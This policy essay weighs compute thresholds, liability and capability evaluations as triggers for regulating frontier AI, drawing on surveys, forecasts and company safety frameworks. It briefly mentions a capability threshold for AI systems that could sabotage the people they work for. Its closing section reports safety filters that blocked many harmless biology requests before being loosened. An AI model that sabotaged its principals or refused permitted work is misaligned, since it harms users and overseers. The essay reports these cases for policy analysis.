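Snover, in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, gives an engineer's version of the argument. If a system can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", it makes no difference how clever the model inside it is. Hooker partly agrees, noting that real products often combine several models with other software, and that a compute count for one model misses the risk of the whole product.

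Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong with the model and others with the system or its deployment, and that ruling out either kind is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow some exceptions, such as training a model to refuse to produce sexual abuse images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Snover's example depends on an engineer who has restricted the outputs, but the developer of a general-purpose model leaves that to its customers, and some of them will not do it.

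The difference between judging a model safe and choosing it for examination matters more for triggers. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that no examination can certify that people won't misuse a model. But they still want testers to attack the best models, so that society gets early warning of what criminals could do with them. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that finds a danger it can't fix would have been better off not looking. Someone has to choose which models to test before the misuse occurs, which is impossible under a rule that applies only once a use is known. Their argument is therefore a strong objection to clearing or banning a model on its properties alone, but only a weak objection to using those properties to decide which models to test.

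Use remains the better trigger for many harms, such as discrimination in hiring, as Heim and Koessler agree. But a drawback of relying on downstream defences alone is that, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, they place a heavy burden on the rest of society, which has to adapt, for instance, to the fact that any video may be fake.

### What a filter costs

How much a filter's weaknesses matter depends on the consequences of its mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 300 general-purpose models are dangerous, and that a full examination costs $2 million per model and always detects a dangerous one. Examining every model would cost $600 million. If a filter selects 60 models, 9 of them dangerous, examining only those would cost $120 million, but the filter would produce 51 false positives and miss one dangerous model.

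The filter saves $480 million, so it is the better choice only if examining the missed model would avert less than that in expected harm. If the model had a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected harm would be $100 million and the filter would be better. At 10 percent, the expected harm would be $1 billion and the regulator should examine all 300 models. Real examinations would miss some dangers, which favours the filter. If they revealed a danger only half the time, the expected harm from the missed model would have to reach $960 million before examining every model became worthwhile.

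A regulator can also examine only some of the remaining 240 models. Suppose a second trigger, such as user numbers or an alert from scientists, picked out 20 of them, including the missed one. Examining those 20 would cost $40 million, which would be worthwhile if it averted more than $40 million in harm.

The costs are very different if the trigger sets off a halt instead of an examination. If withdrawing a harmless model costs its developer and customers $50 million, halting all 60 selected models without examining them would waste $2.55 billion on the 51 harmless ones. Extending the halt to all 300 would add 239 mistaken halts and cost another $11.95 billion, which would be justified only if the expected harm from the missed model were almost $12 billion. The threshold for a halt should therefore be much higher than the threshold for an examination.

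| Rule in the invented example | Cost of examinations | Cost of mistaken halts | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine all 300, halt the dangerous ones | $600 million | None | 0 |
| Examine the 60 selected, halt the dangerous ones | $120 million | None | 1 |
| Halt the 60 selected without examination | None | $2.55 billion | 1 |
| Halt all 300 without examination | None | $14.5 billion | 0 |

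Examining the 60 models before halting any of them costs $120 million and avoids 51 mistaken halts. This is worthwhile if a mistaken halt costs more than about $2.4 million, which supports Heim and Koessler's view that compute should lead to scrutiny and not straight to restrictions. In response to Hooker, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that a threshold for registration can be rough, but one that restricts deployment needs careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that officials can change. It adds that cost and compute may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies able to evaluate AI risks well.

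### Control before and after the harm

So far, oversight has come before any harm, which economists call ex ante control. Control that reacts to harm is called ex post, and its standard form is liability, under which whoever caused the harm pays for it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that decide whether regulation or liability works better: whether the regulator or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

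Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) puts most of this into a formula. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would cause harm h. The socially optimal x minimises x + p(x)h. But if the company has assets y and would be sued with probability q, it will minimise x + p(x) · q · min(h, y). It acts as if the harm were q times h, or q times its assets if those are smaller. A hypothetical developer with $5 billion in assets, a model that could do $100 billion of damage and a 50% chance of being sued would therefore take the care appropriate to a harm of $2.5 billion.

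Regulation does not depend on what a company can pay. But in Shavell's model, the regulator does not know how much harm each company could do, so it sets one standard for all of them. The best single standard suits the average company, which makes it too strict for the safer ones and too lax for the most dangerous. The regulator can use a trigger such as compute to roughly tell these companies apart.

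Shavell found that it is generally best to combine regulation with liability and to set a lower standard than regulation alone would need, because liability pushes the riskier companies to do more than the standard requires. Liability adds nothing if companies are able to pay very little in damages or are very unlikely to be sued. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) also found that regulation and liability can complement each other when companies are unsure how a court would judge them.

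This bears on Sacks's proposal to rely on product liability. Liability suits harms that victims can trace to a product and that its maker can pay for. It suits a catastrophe much less well, since the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* favours regulation where companies are too poor to pay, but liability for very improbable events, because writing and enforcing rules is slow and expensive. An AI catastrophe might be both improbable and too large to pay for. Inability to pay seems to matter more, since even a cheap system of liability achieves little if nobody can collect the damages.

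An incident trigger combines features of both. It takes effect after an event, as a lawsuit does, but it leads to a report, an investigation or a recall instead of damages. Limited assets matter less, because an authority can order a recall even if the company could pay for only a hundredth of the harm. The chance of escaping notice matters just as much, because a company that expects nobody to trace an incident to its model has little reason to report it.

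Waiting for incidents also saves money. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012), Shavell points out that regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not any harm has occurred, while courts apply a negligence rule only after harm. In the example of the 300 models, a regulator that examined only the five with a reported incident would spend $10 million instead of $120 million. But society would bear the first harm. That may be acceptable for harms that begin small and recur, since regulators can use the first report to protect later victims. The savings are not worth it for the kind of catastrophe that California's law is meant to prevent, unless the trigger also covers near misses that give warning.

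### What experts said in 2024

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts many of these questions in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, 268 from an AI expert network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and 111 AI researchers from outside it. The 166 who took part rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Every question was optional, so most statements had fewer than 166 ratings.

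The respondents agreed most on how thresholds should work in general. They wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify (an average of 1.56), governments can enforce (1.46), and regulators keep up to date (1.47). They worried that conflicts of interest could influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set them alone (−1.43), did not want governments to set them alone either (−0.42), and preferred panels that include companies, officials, academics and affected people (1.08).

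They also agreed that different thresholds should serve different purposes. They clearly supported capability thresholds (1.13) and risk thresholds (1.07), but the average was only 0.28 on whether any threshold should use compute, the statement that divided them most. They were more favourable to compute when a statement gave it a limited role.

| Statement about compute thresholds | Average agreement |
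|---|---|
| They should not be used alone to decide that a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| A developer that exceeds one should carry out further risk assessments | 0.97 |
| It should notify an independent public body | 0.79 |
| They should help identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be defined by compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

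This is close to Heim and Koessler's position, but a main part of their case is that compute has its clearest advantage over the other triggers before training, and the respondents cared less about that stage. They strongly favoured checking before deployment whether a system exceeds a threshold (1.46) and were lukewarm about checking before training (0.46).

Respondents disagreed about using compute to select systems for scrutiny, and the split was partly between industry and everyone else. Those from the private sector leaned slightly against it (−0.17 on average), while the others were in favour (0.79). Schuett and colleagues report that the confidence interval for this difference excludes zero, but the groups may have been small. The published averages would fit as few as 12 people from the private sector and 33 from elsewhere (−0.167 is −2/12, for example, and 0.788 is 26/33). The survey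 also cannot separate self-interest from knowledge as reasons for the difference. People in companies would bear the burden of scrutiny, and they may also know better how poorly compute predicts what a model can do.

A public consultation on the OECD's website, open from late July to 1 October 2024, drew 45 participants, who answered six open questions. Three of them had also taken the survey. Twenty-five called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 19 valued it as a proxy for ability that regulators could use before a model is developed and deployed. Twenty-six said compute should only complement other thresholds, three thought it sufficient alone, and four strongly opposed using it. Fourteen wanted thresholds that reflect how people use a system and how widely they use it.

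The consultation is not independent evidence for the theory, because many participants had clearly read the theoretical papers. Eight recommended Heim and Koessler's paper and seven recommended Hooker's. One quoted answer repeats a sentence from Heim and Koessler's summary almost word for word, and another follows Hooker's warning that a threshold set too high becomes "decorative". Schuett also co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and partners in the project wrote both that paper and Heim and Koessler's, so the survey's statements reflect the categories in those papers.

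The organisers also did not draw the survey sample at random, and almost half of the respondents lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. The averages can show which proposals met little resistance among people who work on AI policy and where they disagree, but not what share of all experts holds a given view. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and that its focus on models may have discouraged answers about larger systems. Respondents who shared Narayanan and Kapoor's view could rate the compute statements low, but had to use the comment boxes to explain that the regulator should look at how a model is used.

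The respondents also answered when the American threshold of 10^26 operations still concerned future models. In July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above it. By late 2026, on Sacks's estimate, the leading models were well past it.

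## Counts and measurements: what a compute threshold catches and misses

Sacks's figure of 10^27 FLOP for the leading models is an outsider's estimate. Most AI companies keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have to estimate which models a threshold covers from parameter counts, chips or test scores. These estimates easily separate a very large model from a small one but are much less reliable near a threshold. A statement from Anthropic in December 2026 suggests that outsiders have also overestimated the training compute of some of the most capable models.

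### Estimating training compute

The usual formula for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the words or parts of words that the model learns from. The 6 covers two steps. To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which costs about 2N operations per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, or 4N.

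Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. With 15 trillion tokens, a model crosses 10^25 at about 111 billion parameters and 10^26 at about 1.1 trillion. The 70-billion-parameter model would also cross the EU's threshold if trained on 24 trillion tokens.

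The formula works well for real models of this kind. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation, which allowed for the long texts in part of the training data, gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent.

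The formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so N is the number of active parameters. Training a mixture with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, on 15 trillion tokens would take only 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold despite the model's size.

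Another method multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed, the training time and the share of that speed they actually reach, usually between 20 and 60 percent. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each capable of nearly 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, the chips would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. This difference is small compared with the factor of ten between the European and American thresholds, but it can determine whether a model near either threshold crosses it. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both figures and regulators to use the geometric mean, although the guidance in their annex uses the harmonic mean. If a developer's two estimates were 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 ×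 10^25, the geometric mean would be just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean just below it, so the choice of average would determine whether the model falls into the EU's stricter class.

### What belongs in the total

The formula describes a model that learns from a fixed set of data. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, so both the attempts and the learning use compute. They train on synthetic data generated by other models and reuse parts of older models. Post-training, the work done after pre-training, once took little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, took about 1 percent of the total compute for Llama 3.1 405B. For DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, post-training took about 20 percent.

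Under one proposal, the count would include all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, along with any that produces training material tailored to the model's current state. This would cover most reinforcement learning. The proposal's example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it about 10^11, so counting only the learning would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation.

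They would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could also use. That compute is hard to establish, because a developer may generate 100 answers and keep only the best one. But a recital in the EU's AI Act counts it, so their proposal conflicts with the law it is meant to help apply.

| Computation | How Erben and colleagues would count it |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning of the final model | In full |
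| The model's own attempts during reinforcement learning | In full |
| Distillation, where a "teacher" model guides the training | The cost of running the teacher, but not of training it |
| Reusable synthetic data | Only the cost of training on it |
| Several trained models merged into one | Any shared base once, plus the extra training of each |
| Trained models reused as parts of a mixture of experts | Only the compute of the largest one |
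| Abandoned experiments | Not counted |
| Answering users' questions after release | Not counted |

To limit paperwork, developers would not have to track in detail operations that together use less than 20 percent of the total compute, unless the authority asks. This is reasonable for measuring compute, but small amounts of compute can still change what a model does. The Allen Institute for AI used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP to train its Tülu 405B model to prefer better answers, one part in 80,000 of the compute used for the original model. The average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues call the overall gain marginal but warn that such techniques can greatly improve particular abilities, including some that matter for systemic risk.

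### How many models cross each threshold

Epoch AI, which maintains a public database of AI models, identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in a list from mid-2025. It estimated that two of them, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26), were above 10^26. Another 22 were probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule them out. If the 33 were all classified correctly, the true number could have been anywhere from about 33 to 55.

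Such mistakes are likely, because Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. Where a developer has published too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so the method would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. The method also tends to overestimate the compute of developers that train unusually efficiently, since their models score well with less compute.

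Counting the false positives among covered models would require establishing which of them are harmless. Erben and colleagues argue that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They recommend raising it to 10^26, with the aim of examining only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Some models on Epoch AI's list support their view. Inflection-2, from 2023, used about 10^25 FLOP, and much more capable models have long since overtaken it.

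The number of models above the threshold will keep growing if the threshold stays where it is. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how fast. They projected that the world's total compute for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that developers would use 40 percent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 percent of that year's training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions to get a range.

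| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 14 (7 to 25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 15 (6 to 29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 16 (7 to 31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 15 (7 to 35) |

These are median forecasts from Kumar and Manning, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The intervals contain every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but this is weak support because much of the model's data comes from those years. The intervals also leave out some kinds of error. The database includes only notable models, such as widely cited or widely used ones, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high. On the other hand, the EU's rules don't apply to models that nobody offers in Europe.

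Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar result with a different method, which starts from investment in the largest training run. It projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 under more cautious assumptions, 80 under more aggressive ones) and over 200 by the start of 2030. It counts only new training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it are a single entry. Erben and colleagues' projections were much less certain, ranging from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

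### Thresholds relative to the largest model

Kumar and Manning also tested the kind of automatic threshold that Heim and Koessler discuss, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. The last column of the table shows that a regulator would have about 15 new models to deal with each year, however fast the industry grew. The other columns are running totals, so comparing them with the last column exaggerates the difference. On the median forecast, about 48 new models would cross 10^25 in 2028, roughly three times as many as the automatic threshold would catch that year.

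One company can sharply raise a relative threshold by releasing a single model. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run before February 2025 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The release of Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. Only six of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure would still have been above it, and Llama 3.1 405B would have dropped out even though the model had not changed.

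Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall trend in training compute instead of a single model, which would smooth out such jumps. They also point out that leading companies could influence a relative threshold by choosing what to disclose. Announcing an enormous training run would raise the threshold for everyone, while keeping compute secret would hold it down. The regulator would need reliable figures for the largest models, and companies guard those figures most closely.

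A relative threshold can be based on performance instead of compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as general-purpose ones that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art. The best open-weight model would currently meet that definition in at least one dangerous field. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. A definition like this would catch an efficient developer that a compute threshold misses, but it would need agreed tests.

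### What coverage costs

The drawbacks of coverage matter more as a threshold covers more models. One possible drawback is that companies delay releases in places with demanding rules, or never release a model there. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI in June 2026, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7 percent for the UK. Meta had the highest rate, with about 26 percent of its releases delayed or withheld in the EU.

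GovAI used public sources to judge the main cause in each of 68 cases. It tentatively attributes 56 to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of compute or missing language support. But the regulation was mostly data protection law, especially where companies had trained on personal data. John Lidiard, one of the report's authors, also told Euronews (2026) that the primary cause was the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.

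The report found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. Little evidence could be expected, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The UK offers a rough comparison because it has similar data protection law but no compute threshold in its legislation. The gap between the EU's 11 percent and the UK's 7 percent is about 15 releases in eight years, which GovAI attributes to stricter enforcement of data protection in the EU and slower guidance on how the rules apply. In the first five months of 2026, when the AI Act's duties already applied, no publicly released model reached either market late.

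So far, the figures do not support the claim that the 10^25 threshold keeps models out of Europe. They do not measure the threshold's other effects, such as the staff time and legal advice it requires or the products that a small company never starts because of it. Repeating the study with data from after August 2026 would be a much better test.

### Capable models below 10^26

Forecasts of model counts assume that leading developers keep building larger models. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's Claude models, and that most of those released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises the post. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes its claim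 that these models include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". It also reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning and other post-training, so a narrow definition of training does not explain it.

McCandlish gave no figures for individual models. "Most" allows for exceptions, and one commenter on LessWrong thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above 10^26. Sacks's figure of 10^27 could still be right for other companies. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data.

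Anthropic has an interest here, because the statement supports its proposal to lower the US threshold to 10^25. But McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models and so affect Anthropic more than most other developers, which a company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to point out.

Earlier information from Anthropic fits the statement. In March 2025, the company told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Epoch AI's central estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than three times as much compute, while compute for the largest training runs has been growing more than fourfold a year.

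Lack of money does not explain this. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the computing for a final training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, less than 1 percent of that quarter's spending. Much of Anthropic's compute presumably goes to serving customers and to experiments, which training thresholds don't count.

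If McCandlish is right, a threshold of 10^26 misses some of the models that regulators most want to see. He said that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face intrusion outside the scope of regulation. His statement also weakens the advice to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26. Erben and colleagues wanted a threshold that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they assumed that these would be the models with the most compute. For at least one leading developer, that assumption seems to have failed within about a year. The EU could still designate a Claude model below the threshold, but it would have to designate each such model individually.

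California's law depends less on each model's training compute. If Anthropic has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations, it has the company-wide duties of a frontier developer. The transparency reports required for new frontier models would still not cover Claude models below that threshold.

### How the meaning of a threshold drifts

McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains in ability to better algorithms as well as more compute. As algorithms improve, models need less compute to reach a given ability, so a fixed threshold will miss some models it would once have caught. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about 2.1 years (log(10) / log(3)). The same drop takes 3.3 years if the compute needed halves each year, and 1.4 years if it falls to a fifth.

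Nobody knows the true rate for the leading models with much confidence. To measure it, researchers would have to train large models repeatedly, with and without each improvement, which Erben and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive at the scale of the leading models. They suggest that regulators fund these experiments. Progress also tends to come in sudden steps, so a yearly average may be a poor guide to the next year.

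Efficiency also varies between developers at any one time. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares three families of language models on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter found no obvious single algorithm that explained the difference. One test of three old model families is weak evidence, but if gaps of this size are common, a compute threshold will catch a wasteful developer's model and miss an equally capable one that was trained more efficiently.

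A threshold that tracks danger would quickly move apart from one that tracks the leading companies, even if both started at 10^26. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the first has to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years to keep tracking the same ability. The second has to rise to about 2.1 × 10^27 in the same time if the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, the trend in Epoch AI's forecast. The two thresholds would then be nearly 200 times apart, so a regulator that leaves the number at 10^26 won't serve either purpose for long.

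In 2025, Erben and colleagues thought that training compute was still growing faster than efficiency, but they identified two developments that would undermine compute thresholds. Developers might stop building larger base models and improve existing ones with little additional compute, which would make compute useless as a trigger. Efficiency might also start improving faster than compute grows. They saw no sign of the first and considered the second more pressing. McCandlish's statement suggests that the second is now a practical problem, at least at Anthropic. He also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run.

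Distillation, or training on a larger model's outputs, adds to the drift. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment with grade-school mathematics, where models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to solve 80 percent of the problems. Extra training on synthetic data raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45 to 68 percent, using about 2 percent of the compute of its original training. Small models like this seem to lack the flexible reasoning of large ones, so the result does not show that anyone can reproduce all of a leading model's abilities with little compute. But a model with only one dangerous ability may still be enough to concern a regulator.

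The third cause of drift is computation at the time of use. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's voluntary approach and found that none of them imposes any duty based on this computation. Erben and colleagues accept this gap, arguing that such computation mostly happens after the model has left its developer. Computation at the time of use also makes models harder to count. Epoch AI could not estimate the compute of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 from their test scores, because part of their performance came from computation during the tests.

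### Accounting rules and avoidance

Whether a developer is gaming a compute threshold depends largely on what the rules count. Neither California's definition nor the EU's counts the computation a model uses to answer customers, and California's does not mention synthetic data. A developer that shifts work from a counted category to an uncounted one lowers its official total without making its model less capable.

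Erben and colleagues expect every definition to create incentives of this kind. They recommend a broad rule with few exceptions, and advise against exempting training meant to make a model safer, because the same training often makes it more capable. Yet some of their exceptions are open to abuse. They admit that developers could exploit the one that counts only the largest of several models in a mixture, and would revisit it if that happened. In 2025 they saw no evidence that this would become a common way around the thresholds.

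Low compute alone is not evidence of avoidance, because companies have good commercial reasons to train efficiently. Anthropic has publicly asked for a threshold that would cover more of its models. A threshold may still influence research by favoring techniques that use less counted compute. Even the developer may find it hard to tell how much the law affected a particular design decision.

Outsiders would also have trouble proving deliberate avoidance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. Regulators therefore could not easily tell whether a company had understated its compute or left out a training run.

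Some checks are possible without new technology. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a developer's two estimates with each other and with its energy use, and treating a more than tenfold discrepancy as evidence of a violation. That would expose gross misreporting, but a developer could report half its true figure without being flagged. Records from cloud companies would be more precise, though about three quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, and some AI developers own theirs. Employees could also report violations, and the AI Act already extends EU whistleblower protection to them.

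They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This might uncover a false report, but it would also single out honest developers who have found a better way to train. On McCandlish's account, Anthropic would be one of the first developers a regulator investigated.

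## Controlled tests: capability evaluations as a trigger

A capability trigger does not depend on how much compute a developer used or reported, but it requires skilled testers and a lot of interpretation. AI companies have run most capability tests so far, under rules they wrote themselves. A safety framework describes how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these frameworks remain voluntary, though California's law requires large developers to follow the ones they publish.

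### From a harm to a safeguard

To design a capability trigger, developers start with a harm and identify the model abilities that would make it more likely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, describes two such abilities for attacks with chemical or biological weapons. The lower threshold, which the company's test reports call CB-1, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use a known weapon. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

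The developer then chooses proxy tests, since nobody can safely test the ability itself. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports roughly ten kinds of test in this field, including knowledge questions, long virology tasks, probing by experts, and trials of how much the model helped people with planning.

Next, the testers try to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They may ask the model to reason step by step, give it software tools or let it try many times. A determined user could do the same after release, so testers who made less effort would underestimate the danger.

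Comparing the results with the threshold takes judgement, because no test score corresponds to "significantly help". In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance. Its staff now base their argument on all the evidence, and the company acknowledges in its current policy that it cannot say in much detail beforehand which tests will be decisive.

If a model reaches CB-1, Anthropic applies a set of protections called ASL-3. These include classifiers (AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content), rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model. For CB-2, the company plans protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use.

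OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow a similar sequence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets two levels in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels and uses early-warning tests to flag models before they reach one.

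All three companies choose the harms in advance, so the trigger is only partly independent of how a model will be used. The companies don't need to know what customers will do with a model, but they have to guess which uses would be worst, and their guesses differ. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities its framework tracks, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. A manipulative model could therefore set off Google DeepMind's trigger but not OpenAI's.

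One of Anthropic's thresholds also depends directly on use. It covers AI systems that could sabotage the people they work for, but only if people rely on those systems heavily and the systems have extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could meet the threshold inside an AI company but not on a shop's help desk.

### Safeguards for a danger nobody could rule out

Tests often don't settle whether a model near a capability threshold has crossed it. The developer can then wait for proof that it has before applying the safeguards, or apply them until somebody shows that it has not. The second approach, precautionary classification, accepts more false positives to reduce false negatives.

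An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model that came close therefore needed stronger safeguards even if nobody had shown that it had crossed one. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give novices the kind of help the lower biology threshold describes, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models that year for the same reason.

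By September 2026 Anthropic had become more certain about the lower threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the model has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2, a judgement the company holds "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also placed that model between the two thresholds. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the biology tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

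In November, Anthropic also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. That doubt matters more at CB-2 than at CB-1, because in 2025 uncertainty was enough for Anthropic to place a model above CB-1, while in 2026 it kept models below CB-2 despite some uncertainty. The practical difference may be small, since Opus 5.5 already has what Anthropic calls expanded biological safeguards, and the company's plan for CB-2 is largely to extend its protections to more uses.

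Precaution is much less disruptive when it leads to filters instead of a halt. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered in two forms. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations that pass a check can use Mythos for work that those safeguards would block. A biologist with a legitimate project loses some time applying but can still get the model's help.

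Even when a company is right that a model needs a filter, the filter can block far too many harmless requests. When Anthropic launched the first Fable model in June, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch such requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and passed the question to a less capable model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent two months later, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic had evidently decided that most of those blocks were unnecessary.

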